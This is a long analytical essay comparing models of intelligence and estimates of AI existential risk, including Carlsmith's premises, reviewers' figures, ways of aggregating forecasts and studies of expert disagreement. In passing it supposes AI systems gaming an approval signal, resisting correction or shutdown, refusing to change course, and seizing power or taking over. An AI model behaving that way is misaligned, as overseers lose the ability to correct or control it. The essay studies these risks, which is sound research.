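In their essay "AI is easy to control", Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope put the risk of human extinction from future AI at 1% and call it "a tail risk worth considering", according to Byrnes's *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. Byrnes is much more pessimistic.

Belrose and Pope compare AI with people. A developer can read and change every number in a neural network and repeat the same test a thousand times with small changes, while an employer can't look inside an employee's brain, rewrite part of it, or rerun a job interview in that way. A person may also harbour a secret desire for years without acting on it. Training adjusts a network's numbers directly, and they think it would tend to take apart whatever supported such a desire and use it for something that improved performance. The argument doesn't require the AI to be a language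 model, so it could still hold if a change of design undermined the case for language agents.

*Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"* replies that having a network's numbers is very different from understanding them, and that research on interpreting them is slow. Training can also remove only the goals that lower a system's score. Suppose that, throughout training, people press an approval button exactly when they are happy with an answer. A system whose goal is to make people happy and one whose goal is to get the button pressed will get identical scores, so the scores won't push the network from one goal to the other. The two systems will behave differently only when there is a way to get the button pressed without making anybody happy. Developers could look for such cases and add them to the training, so control may well be easier than it is with people. Whether it is easy enough to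 justify the 1% estimate depends on how many of these cases developers miss.

The philosopher Yum, however, argued that AI which is easier to align is also more useful to malicious people, so alignment work could make us less safe overall. Kirk-Giannini shares many of Yum's concerns but replies that the central claim about language agents was about losing control of AI, not deliberate misuse.

An obedient agent that works for a terrorist is still goal-directed, so the extra danger from misuse mostly counts toward *a* in the formula. If *a* is 10%, with 8 percentage points from misalignment and 2 from misuse, then better control that cuts the 8 to 1 and doubles the 2 to 4 lowers *a* to 5%. But if misalignment contributes only 1 point at the start, and better control cuts it to 0.1 while still doubling misuse to 4, *a* rises from 3% to 4.1%. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that optimists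 about alignment have more reason than pessimists to share Yum's worry.

### Intelligence that gives limited power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They accept that AI may transform society, but reject treating it like a separate species. They use the comparison to describe current AI, predict its foreseeable future, and recommend how to treat it.

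Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a clever method has little effect until people build products around it and reorganise their work to use them. Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology* illustrate the stages with language models. The models are the invention, and a code editor that uses them is an innovation. Individuals then make simple apps with the editor, and much later society adapts, perhaps to software that is different for every user. He stresses the gap between models and products, and warns that we can't learn whether a product is useful by testing the model. He and Kapoor expect the whole process to take decades.

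Slow spread would lower *a* because people would have more chances to find mistakes, whereas an intelligence explosion would raise it by leaving them fewer. The model also lowers *g*, but only if goal-directedness requires independence from human control, because companies can sell many agents that people still supervise. It has little effect on *b*, because technologies that are normal in this sense still cause accidents and arm criminals.

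Narayanan and Kapoor decline to give a probability of catastrophe because they don't think anybody has a sound basis for one. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the rules of the game. There is no comparable set of past cases or precise model for AI catastrophe, so estimates rest on personal judgement and differ by orders of magnitude. Critics and supporters can easily mistake the refusal to give a number for a very low estimate.

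Events in 2026 are some evidence against this model, though less than they may seem. The hundreds of mathematical manuscripts that Genewein and colleagues mention show that the methods are improving very fast. Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this, since their prediction is about how fast society changes, and new proofs don't change how hospitals are run. The use of agents inside AI companies is harder to reconcile with their model, because these companies don't have to wait for customers or regulators, and a dangerous system would appear there first. The attack on Hugging Face took place during a developer's own test, before there was any product to adopt.

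*AI is not normal technology* argues that even if AI's impacts arrive gradually at first, it doesn't follow that AI is continuous with earlier technologies. AI agents may be able to do some of the work that makes adoption slow, such as rewriting a company's old software so that other agents can use it, whereas electricity could not connect a factory to the grid.

The physicist Michael Nielsen raises an objection concerning b in *ASI existential risk*. He argues that the fundamental danger of superintelligence is the raw power it confers and the lower barriers to creating dangerous technologies. Many people, he says, find a rogue AI implausible and mistakenly dismiss existential risk altogether. His objection applies to every model in this section, but slow spread is an especially poor defence against this danger. The average hospital may take 20 years to adopt a technology, but only one group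 has to adopt it to build a weapon, though that group would still need some time to turn a design into one.

### Intelligence that becomes less coherent

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), then a researcher at Google Brain, proposed the hot mess theory of intelligence, which holds that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behaviour tends to be. Pursuing only one well-defined goal is an extremely strong constraint, which he expects to become harder to satisfy as a system becomes more complex. For example, a chess program is designed only to win, while its programmer may want to finish the program, see more of the children and lose weight, but spend the evening watching television instead.

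To test the idea, Sohl-Dickstein asked experts to rank animals, people, organisations and machine learning models by intelligence and, independently, by coherence. According to Anthropic, which later measured the incoherence of its own and other models, the experts judged the smarter entities to be less coherent. *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* quotes and disputes his conclusion that AGI is unlikely to lead to "superhuman pursuit of a misaligned goal".

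The survey is weak evidence. Its creator sent it to his friends and it measured their impressions, according to *Notes on the hot mess theory of AI misalignment*. Those impressions may partly reflect how many things an entity can do. An ant, for example, can do few things, so it has few ways to behave inconsistently.

The same notes suggest asking how much influence a system has on its environment, whether or not it is coherent. People are probably less coherent than ants, but they have driven far more species to extinction, often without meaning to. An AI system with several inconsistent goals could likewise do a lot of damage while pursuing each of them. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* makes the related point that even a rock counts as extremely coherent by the later measurements.

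Another problem is that developers can deliberately make AI more coherent. Evolution did not select for people who pursue a single objective, and brains are hard to retrain, but developers can train an agent to stay on task and have customers who want that. If customers select for coherence in this way, the pattern among animals and people is weak evidence about AI products. Sohl-Dickstein could reply that organisations also spend money on coherence, through managers and meetings, without becoming very coherent.

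Sohl-Dickstein's hypothesis lowers g if only systems close to an optimiser count as goal-directed. It probably also lowers *a* somewhat, because a system that undermines its own plans is easier to stop. But it moves some of the risk to b, because a powerful system too inconsistent to count as goal-directed could still cause accidents, for example in a power grid. He attaches no probability to the word "unlikely".

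### The models compared

The table includes the models from the previous section. Few of their proponents used this formula, so the entries for *g*, *a* and *b* are inferences from their arguments. The stated probabilities refer to different outcomes and conditions.

| Model of intelligence | g | a | b | Stated probability | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to achieve goals (Legg and Hutter) | Near 1, if assigned goals count | Left open | Left open | Legg in 2011: maybe 5%, maybe 50%, for extinction within a year of something like human-level AI | A system without goals turns out to be decisive |
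| Steering learned from hard problems (Yudkowsky and Soares) | High | Near 1 | Higher, because a plan can be dangerous in itself | Yudkowsky: over 95% | Persistent agents keep to their intended goals when they could safely abandon them |
| Brain-like learning (Byrnes) | High | Very high | Little changed | 90% | AI founds new sciences by open-ended learning and keeps human-like restraint |
| Objective-driven planning (LeCun) | Near 1 | Near 0 | Hardly matters, since g is near 1 | 0% | Guardrails that held in weak planners fail suddenly in strong ones |
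| Intelligence that reflects on its goals (Müller and Cannon) | Unchanged | Lower, if reflection leads to good goals | Unchanged | None | Systems that reason well about ethics still pursue harmful goals |
| Intelligence explosion (Good) | Higher, if racing developers automate their part | Higher | Higher | None | AI does most AI research, but progress doesn't accelerate |
| Services (Drexler) | Lower for open-ended goals | Lower, if services come first | Unchanged or higher | None | Companies routinely join services into agents with open-ended goals |
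| Simulation of characters | Depends on what users ask for | Lower, if the characters are human-like | Unchanged | None | A model pursues the same goal whatever character it is playing |
| Language agents (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini) | High | Lower for misalignment, perhaps higher for misuse | Unchanged | 0.05% or 1.9%, for misalignment only, given AGI | Agents' written goals fail to predict what they do |
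| Easily controlled networks (Belrose and Pope) | Unchanged | Low | Unchanged | 1%, for extinction | A harmful goal survives training intended to remove it |
| Normal technology (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Lower, if goals require independence from people | Lower | Little changed | Declined | Ordinary industries reorganise around AI within a few years |
| Growing incoherence (Sohl-Dickstein) | Lower for optimisers | Somewhat lower | Higher, through accidents | None | More capable models become more consistent on long, difficult tasks |

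## How far the number moves when an assumption changes

The people compared in the last table disagree about several quantities at once, so it is hard to tell which disagreement matters most. This is easier to tell with an estimate built from separate probabilities, because we can change one and keep the rest fixed.

Carlsmith's 5% for the period up to 2070 is the product of six such probabilities, each conditional on the earlier premises.

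| Premise | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that avoid unintended power-seeking are much harder to build than ones that don't but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
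| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith thought making an APS system completely safe would be very difficult. But he gave the third premise 40%, mostly because developers might control a system well enough in practice without perfecting it, and because ordinary testing should expose many unsafe systems before anybody deploys them. He gave the fifth premise only 40% because a trillion dollars in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still far from disempowering everybody, and people would have a chance to respond.

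The first two premises depend on whether AI will be goal-directed. Someone who doubts that AI will plan can give either one a lower probability, but the first also depends on how fast AI improves, so a low probability for it may have nothing to do with goals.

Carlsmith warned against taking his 5% estimate too seriously. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood, and low and high guesses for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%. When he raised the total to more than 10% in May 2022, he didn't say in his note which premises had changed. More confidence about goal-directedness could hardly explain the increase by itself, because the total would be only 9.9% even if the first two premises were certain.

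The total also covers only misaligned power-seeking, so it isn't a full p(doom). Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking cases that don't fit his premises, such as a system that somebody builds out of scientific curiosity.

### One premise at a time

Open Philanthropy asked a number of people to review the report. *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, which Carlsmith put online, collects 12 reviewers' answers. Their totals range from 0.00002% (Thorstad) to over 77% (Soares), so the highest is more than three million times the lowest.

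Thorstad gave a probability of 20% to the incentives premise, which says that people will have good reason to build planners. Using that figure in Carlsmith's calculation, with everything else unchanged, lowers the total from 5.1% to 1.3%, a factor of four. Thorstad also gave the third premise, on the difficulty of alignment, a probability of 0.1%. Changing only that premise lowers the total to about 0.01%, a factor of 400.

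Ten of the reviewers gave comparable answers for at least the first five premises. The last column below shows how Carlsmith's total changes if we replace one of his answers with the lowest or highest given by the reviewers other than Thorstad.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Ten reviewers | Without Thorstad | Carlsmith's total after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 10–90% | 10–90% | 0.8–7.1% |
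| 2. Incentives | 80% | 20–90% | 50–90% | 3.2–5.8% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 0.1–80% | 15–80% | 1.9–10.3% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 10–95% | 10–95% | 0.8–7.5% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 0.5–95% | 20–95% | 2.6–12.2% |
| 6. Catastrophe (nine answers) | 95% | 50–98% | 50–98% | 2.7–5.3% |

With Thorstad included, the biggest disagreement by far appears to be about alignment difficulty, where the highest answer is 800 times the lowest. Without him, the highest is about five times the lowest, and the widest disagreements are about when APS systems will be feasible and whether they will do a trillion dollars of damage. Thorstad's answers on alignment and disempowerment account for nearly all of the difference between him and the others. If Carlsmith's 40% replaced each of those two answers, Thorstad's total would be 0.7%, which is higher than two of the other reviewers' totals.

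The other nine reviewers' answers on incentives differed by less than a factor of two. They mostly agreed that people would have strong reasons to build goal-directed systems, but disagreed about how soon that would be possible and what would happen afterwards. The three lowest answers on feasibility came from reviewers who expected advanced AI to take longer.

Moderate disagreements compound when they are in the same direction. The forecaster Eli Lifland assigned higher probabilities than Carlsmith to four premises and the same probabilities to the other two. None of his probabilities was more than twice Carlsmith's, but his overall estimate was 30%, about six times Carlsmith's.

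Two reviewers can reach the same total for opposite reasons. Wallace thought there was a 10% chance that APS systems would be feasible by 2070, but a 95% chance of high-impact failures if the earlier premises held. An anonymous software engineer gave 90% and 10% for the same two questions. Both ended up with an overall risk of about 2%. If APS systems became feasible tomorrow, Wallace's answers would imply a risk of about 17%, and the engineer's about 2.5%.

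These reviewers had all read the same argument, so their answers are good evidence of where informed readers can disagree. The answers don't reliably show how many experts hold each view. Open Philanthropy chose whom to ask, one economist declined to have a review published, and two reviews went online in late 2022 and 2023, well after the report. Carlsmith also says the premises are imprecise, and one anonymous reviewer may have misread the last one. A panel of 21 superforecasters later assessed the same premises.

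### Whether many steps make the total too low

Soares, Kokotajlo and Lifland all suspected that multiplying the probabilities of several premises pushes estimates down. Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. People hesitate to give any single premise a very high probability, so every extra premise lowers the total. Someone who never gives a premise more than 90% can't get more than about 53% from six premises, or 28% from twelve.

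People may also estimate the chance of each premise without assuming that the earlier ones hold. Suppose that alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that each of two premises has a 90% chance of holding if it is hard and a 10% chance if it is easy. Each premise alone has a 50% chance, and multiplying these gives 25%. But if the first premise holds, alignment is probably hard, so the second has an 82% chance. The chance that both hold is therefore 0.5 × 0.82, or 41%.

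Lifland thought that listing the steps to a catastrophe made people picture one dangerous system, when they should ask whether the world can reach a state in which nobody deploys one. If ten developers each have an independent 10% chance of deploying a system that disempowers humanity, the probability that at least one does is 65%. Soares similarly thought that we should treat survival as the outcome that needs many things to go right. If survival required six steps with an 80% chance each, the probability of catastrophe would be 74%, compared with 26% if catastrophe required six such steps.

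If all ten developers use the same training methods, their systems may be safe or unsafe together, which would put the risk closer to 10% than to 65%. Carlsmith replied to Lifland that a full account of success would have to cover much that his report set aside, including misuse of well-behaved AI and disasters unrelated to AI. Lifland accepted this but still thought it important to ask which situations would be stable enough to prevent a catastrophe.

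Carlsmith anticipated the general objection. He pointed out that some events do require many conditions, and that an argument with few premises can hide this. Bias in one method also doesn't show that another is better. As a check, he rewrote his argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which again gives about 5%. This check is weak because he was already used to the longer version and tried to make his answers consistent.

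The reviewers' answers suggest roughly how large the bias is. Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44%, but he put the total at 65%. That gap is large, but much smaller than the one between him and the reviewers whose totals were below 1%. Reluctance to give high answers can't explain those low totals either. Somebody who wrote 90% six times when they should have written 98% would understate the risk by a factor of about 1.7, which turns 0.8% into 0.5%. The objection has more force against people who answer 50% because they have no idea. Six such answers multiply to 1.6%, which looks like confidence that we are safe.

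### Totals built from other steps

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways humanity might survive. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or a worldwide ban could. If neither does, the AI systems' goals might keep them from destroying us, or people might reliably detect and disable the dangerous ones. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail, so the probability of destruction is the product of four probabilities of failure, each on the assumption that the earlier layers have failed:

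**P(destruction) = (1 − barriers) × (1 − ban) × (1 − alignment) × (1 − oversight)**

If each of the four layers has a 90% chance of working, the risk of destruction is 0.1⁴, or 0.01%. If each has a 50% chance, the risk is 6.25%, and if each has a 10% chance, it is about 66%. The highest of these risks is 6,561 times the lowest. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly apply that ratio to survival, saying that the most optimistic person thinks survival 6,561 times as likely as the most pessimistic does. The probabilities of survival are 99.99% and about 34%, which differ by less than a factor of three.

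They also argue that the risk is probably at least 5%. Suppose you are 80% sure that barriers or a ban will stop AI from becoming extremely powerful. To keep the total risk below 5%, you would have to be more than 75% sure that alignment or oversight will work in the remaining 20% of cases. They think this much confidence is hard to justify given the difficulties with both, partly because the safeguards would have to last for thousands of years.

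In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc objects that Cappelen and colleagues have not shown that high confidence in alignment is unreasonable. Like Thorstad, he accepts that AI systems may want power but says it doesn't follow that they would destroy humanity to get it. If he is right that somebody could reasonably be 90% confident in alignment, the risk in the example falls to 2% at most, and the 5% minimum no longer holds. Cappelen and colleagues reply that they never claimed alignment was very unlikely, and that powerful AI systems that people keep replacing and frustrating would have more reason to fight back. The 5% therefore depends on the same dispute as Carlsmith's third and fifth premises.

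The philosopher Leonard Dung pointed out that this method can miss ways to survive, such as friendly AI systems keeping hostile ones in check, so its estimate tends to be an upper limit on the risk. If we add friendly AI as a fifth layer with a 50% chance of working, the 6.25% falls to about 3.1%. Carlsmith's method can miss ways to be destroyed, so he describes his total as a lower limit. Cappelen and colleagues accept Dung's point in principle but doubt that they have missed much. They compare their method to working out whether a friend will come to a party by listing the likely reasons for staying away. Both limits hold only if the probabilities for the listed steps are right, and most of the disagreement is about those probabilities.

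Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, need a probability of catastrophe to work out how much society should pay to avoid one. They consider "transformative" AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people, and allow two routes to catastrophe:

**p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄**

Here p₁ is the probability that such AI arrives within the chosen period, p₂ that it takes over the most important decisions, and p₃ that its goals are then misaligned. On the second route the AI starts with good goals, and p₄ is the probability that they stop fitting the circumstances and nobody can correct them. For example, an AI-run economy might cause pollution whose dangers become clear only later, and the AI might refuse to change course.

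Growiec and Prettner chose values that roughly reproduce well-known estimates, to show how different beliefs could lie behind them. The values are their own illustrations, not the views of the people quoted. To match Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, they assumed that transformative AI is certain to arrive and gave takeover a 30% chance, misalignment 30% and uncorrectable goals 50%, for a total of about 20%. To match Elon Musk, they used 80% for takeover and 10% for each of the last two, for a total of about 15%. The totals are close, but under the first set of values people probably keep control, while under the second AI probably takes over and treats us well.

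If someone answers 50% to every question, Carlsmith's six premises give a 1.6% chance of catastrophe, the four layers give 6.25%, and Growiec and Prettner's formula gives 18.75%. Asked directly whether AI will cause a catastrophe, the same person would say 50%. The methods define catastrophe slightly differently, but that doesn't explain the gap, because 50% is a possible answer to every question in all of them. People who have no idea how likely a catastrophe is therefore can't rely on a formula to tell them. Breaking the question into steps helps only if they know more about the steps than about the conclusion.

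Growiec and Prettner's formula also sets the risk to zero if AI doesn't take over, though they acknowledge that accidents and misuse would make the true total higher. If transformative AI that never takes over still had a 3% chance of leading to a catastrophe, the total meant to match Amodei's view would rise from about 20% to about 22%. The total meant to match LeCun's, which assumes a 50% chance that transformative AI arrives and 1% for everything else, would rise from 0.01% to 1.5%, or about 150 times. The omission matters far more for an optimist's total, which can leave out nearly all of the risk.

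### Changing g

The earlier formula, g × a + (1 − g) × b, includes both kinds of AI. Suppose that the probability of catastrophe is 20% if the decisive systems are goal-directed and 3% if they are not:

- With g at 0.9: 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 0.03 = 18.3%.
- With g at 0.3: 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.7 × 0.03 = 8.1%.

So a very large change of mind about goals cuts the risk by a bit more than half. If *b* were 15%, the same change would only lower the total from 19.5% to 16.5%. It would also matter little to somebody who thought goal-directed AI was fairly safe. With *a* at 2% and *b* at 1%, the total would fall from 1.9% to 1.3%. The value of *g* therefore matters most to people who think agents are very dangerous and tools are not.

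Carlsmith's figures fit roughly into this formula. His 80% for incentives is the closest thing he has to g, and his last four premises multiply to 9.9%, which is the part of *a* that comes from misaligned power-seeking. Lowering incentives to 20% divided his total by four because he counted no risk from AI without goals of its own. If we give that kind of AI a 3% risk, the same change lowers his total from 5.5% to 2.8%. Both totals leave out any risk in worlds where APS systems never become feasible. Doubts about goal-directedness therefore reduce the overall danger by about half, although they reduce the danger that Carlsmith was measuring by three-quarters.

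The fall from 18.3% to 8.1% depends on *a* and *b* staying the same when *g* changes. That is reasonable if someone has learned something about what developers will build, but a mistake if they have only adopted a stricter definition of a goal. The invented figures below describe one person's beliefs in more detail.

| The decisive systems | Probability | Risk of catastrophe | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
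| Planners with lasting goals of their own | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| Agents that pursue only assigned tasks | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| Systems without goals | 10% | 3% | 0.3% |

The contributions add up to 18.3%. If this person counts both kinds of agent as goal-directed, g is 0.9, *a* is 20% and b is 3%. If they count only planners with lasting goals, g is 0.3, but *a* rises to 40% because the goal-directed group no longer includes the milder agents, and b rises to 9% because the other group now does. The total, 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.7 × 0.09, is still 18.3%. Somebody who used g from the strict definition but kept *a* and b from the broad one would get 8.1%, less than half the original estimate, even though only the definition had changed.

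### Combining models that disagree

Most people aren't certain which model of intelligence is right. Suppose you give a 30% weight to a model on which the risk is 60%, and a 70% weight to one on which it is 1%. The obvious way to combine them is to average the probabilities:

**0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 1% = 18.7%**

Another way is to average the log odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 60% becomes 1.5 and 1% becomes 1/99. We take the logarithm of each, average them with the same weights, and convert the result back into a probability:

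**0.3 × ln(1.5) + 0.7 × ln(1/99) ≈ −3.09, which corresponds to about 4.3%**

Averaging the probabilities gives 18.7%, more than four times the 4.3% from averaging the log-odds, although both methods start from the same beliefs. The average of the probabilities can't fall below 18%, however low the safer model's risk is, and about 96% of it comes from the more dangerous model, which you think is probably wrong. A very low estimate affects the log-odds average much more. If the safer model implied a risk of 0.01% instead of 1%, the average of the probabilities would fall only to 18.0%, but the log-odds average would fall to about 0.2%. If the safer model implied a risk of exactly zero, the log-odds average would be zero too, whatever the other model implied.

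If exactly one of the models is true, and the weights are your probabilities for each, then you should average the probabilities of catastrophe using those weights. Out of 1,000 situations like this, the dangerous model would be true in 300, and 180 of those would end in catastrophe. The safer model would be true in the other 700, and seven of those would end in catastrophe. The total is 187 catastrophes, or 18.7%. A person who accepts these weights and still reports 4.3%, which implies 43 catastrophes, is contradicting themselves. Someone who thinks 18.7% is far too high should give the dangerous model less weight or a lower risk.

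The case for averaging log odds is stronger when the figures come from different people and the weights measure how much we trust each of them. A forecaster who gives 0.01% instead of 1% may know something important, and an ordinary average nearly ignores the difference. Averaging log odds also gives the same result whether we update the forecasts on a new fact before or after combining them, as long as the forecasters agree on how strongly the fact counts. But one wildly overconfident forecaster can pull the whole average down.

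The estimates from the 12 reviewers of Carlsmith's report show both problems. If we treat "over 77%" as 77% and "less than 0.001%" as 0.001%, their average probability is about 17%, most of it from Soares and Kokotajlo. Averaging their log odds instead gives 1.3%. Leaving out Thorstad raises the average probability only to 18%, but raises the log-odds result to 3.4%. The median of all 12, which depends much less on either extreme, is about 3%. None of these figures is a good estimate of what experts generally believe, and anyone who quotes one should specify the method.

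The weights on the models should also change as evidence comes in. Suppose researchers find an AI system pursuing the same unassigned goal across unrelated tasks, and such a finding is three times as likely under the dangerous model as under the safer one. The odds of the dangerous model then go from 3:7 to 9:7, so its weight rises from 30% to about 56%, and the average risk rises from 18.7% to about 34%.

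The hard part in practice is choosing models that exclude each other. Drexler's services and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's language agents could both exist, and an intelligence explosion could begin with either. Giving each row of the last section's table its own weight would count some futures twice and leave others out. It is probably better to start with a few mutually exclusive futures, such as one in which planners with lasting goals are decisive and one in which they are not, and use the models to judge how likely and how dangerous each future is.

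## What studies of expert disagreement found

Two studies looked for the sources of disagreement more directly than the reviews of Carlsmith's report did. One surveyed 111 AI experts on their beliefs about AI's goals and dangers. In the other, 22 people with strongly opposing views were paid to argue for eight weeks.

### Tools and agents in Field's survey

Field emailed his questionnaire to 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at the machine learning conference NeurIPS, and about 10% replied. He based it on transcripts of 42 interviews in which AI experts had explained their views of AI risk to the researcher Vael Gates. He used the language model Claude to extract the main objections and counterarguments and rework the top nine into statements. Respondents rated each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

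People who agreed that "Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated and that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly. Field calls this the view of AI as a controllable tool. People who held it also wanted AGI built sooner. The other view, of AI as an uncontrollable agent, is that sufficiently advanced AI will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

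| Statement | Agree | Mean, safety researchers | Mean, academics | Mean, industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

Safety researchers and people in industry were two points apart on whether the risks are overstated, 1.4 points apart on the off switch, almost one point apart on whether AI will be a tool, and only about a third of a point apart on self-preservation drives. So the two groups seem to disagree less about whether AI will have drives than about whether people could control it if it did.

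These comparisons rest on very few answers. The published percentages and averages imply that only seven or eight safety researchers responded, most of them from a Cambridge fellowship that Field also took part in. If one of them had answered 4 instead of 2, the group's average would have risen by about 0.3. The word "cluster" may also overstate the link between expecting AI to be a tool and thinking the risks are overstated. Field's diagram connects two beliefs if their correlation is at least 0.25. At 0.25, one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other, though the figure for this pair may be higher.

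Agreement scales can't be converted into probabilities either. In the survey, 43% of respondents thought catastrophic risks were overstated and 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Someone who puts the risk at 1% could agree with both, thinking that estimates of 20% are much too high but that 1% still deserves attention. The survey doesn't measure respondents' p(doom), or how probable they think goal-directed AI is.

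### Whether unfamiliarity causes scepticism

Most respondents (63%) had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the term. Among those who knew the idea fairly well, 29% expected AI to be a tool without goals, compared with 41% of the others. About 23 people knew it that well, so the difference is roughly three people and could easily be due to chance. The gap was larger for "scalable oversight", meaning methods for supervising AI more capable than its supervisors. Of those familiar with it, 15% thought we could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

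Field suggests that some scepticism about AI risk comes more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. But the correlation between knowing the research and worrying about AI could equally arise because worried people are more likely to read it. An engineer who thinks of AI as ordinary software has little reason to study why it might resist shutdown. People who already fear AI are more likely to become safety researchers, and they then learn the vocabulary at work.

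Field's experiment gives his explanation little support. He randomly assigned each respondent a short text and asked for their views before and after reading it. Three texts were warnings by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the technologist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Readers became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the warnings had about the same effect as the article. Only 87 people got past this stage, or about 22 per text, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Reading an excerpt for a few minutes also teaches people much less than studying the field would.

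Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, report mixed evidence from a talk that Soares gave at Harvard about his book. They compared the risk estimates that 89 people gave before and after the talk. How much people had already heard about the arguments did not predict their first estimate, which counts against Field's explanation, though the sample included only people who had chosen to attend a talk about AI causing human extinction. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them, for an average rise of 12 percentage points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

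So hearing the case for the first time can make people more worried, at least for a few minutes after an advocate presents it in person. The respondents may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker. A better test would give sceptics weeks to study the arguments and question the people who believe them.

### Eight weeks of argument

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a similar test in April and May 2023. In its 2022 tournament, the median AI expert had given a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster had given 0.38%. Months of discussion had barely narrowed the gap. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly engaged with the arguments.

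In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe the follow-up, an "adversarial collaboration" in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. They recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the probability of extinction below 1%. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety and generalist researchers whom the team expected to put it above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of the concerned participants.

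The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, while the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. They debated online and in about 35 moderated video calls, where participants had to summarise each other's positions. The sceptics also read recommended material and questioned AI risk experts, including some from Google DeepMind. By the end, each side could list the other's best arguments much as the other side put them.

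Neither group's estimates changed much. The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed the change to the public and political reaction to AI that spring, not to anything the sceptics had said. One of these three went from 60% to 30%, partly for this reason.

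The definition of catastrophe was narrower than the one used so far in this report. It required either extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the human population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. A permanent AI takeover that left billions of people alive would not count. One concerned participant lowered their estimate because they had come to think such a takeover was more likely relative to extinction.

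The result is fairly strong evidence that unfamiliarity doesn't explain all scepticism, because these sceptics understood the arguments and still rejected them. It doesn't show how common their view is. Rosenberg and colleagues chose both groups for their disagreement, so the size of the gap can't be used to estimate disagreement among experts in general. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) later published a peer-reviewed version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in *Risk Analysis*.

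### Four sources of disagreement

Rosenberg and colleagues traced much of the gap to four questions:

- **How soon will AI far surpass people in every relevant domain?** Both groups expected AI to outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the others. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected some important tasks to go on needing people, and thought robots would improve more slowly than software.
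- **How often will AI systems develop goals that might lead to human extinction?** The concerned participants thought a sufficiently advanced system very likely to develop such goals. The sceptics thought it possible but saw no compelling reason to expect it.
- **Will it remain difficult to kill everybody?** The sceptics stressed that people live in many remote places. When the question was instead whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within five years, the sceptics' median rose to 1% and the concerned group's to 32%.
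- **How well will society respond?** The sceptics expected warnings to come early enough for people to act on them. Their median probability that people would develop powerful AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, whether by choice or because of the cost, was about 20%, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

The debate about goals repeated many of the arguments covered earlier and added some new ones. One sceptic compared how an indifferent AI might treat humans to how people treat cockroaches, which we kill in our kitchens but don't try to exterminate in the wild. Another put the chance that a sentient AI would seek our extinction at 15%, and thought some of the other sceptics would find that high.

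The concerned participants relied largely on instrumental convergence, but one also doubted that cautious design would help for long. This participant argued that somebody will eventually give a powerful system an unlimited goal, and that a system that is safe only because it can do very little won't be able to stop the powerful one.

The sceptics also objected that nobody had shown power-seeking in practice. The attack on Hugging Face has weakened that objection since 2023, although nothing in that case suggests a goal that would give an AI a reason to kill people.

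Disagreements on these four questions reflected broader differences in outlook. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived, and put more trust in multi-step theoretical arguments. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) adds that sceptics generally see the world as more resilient to catastrophe.

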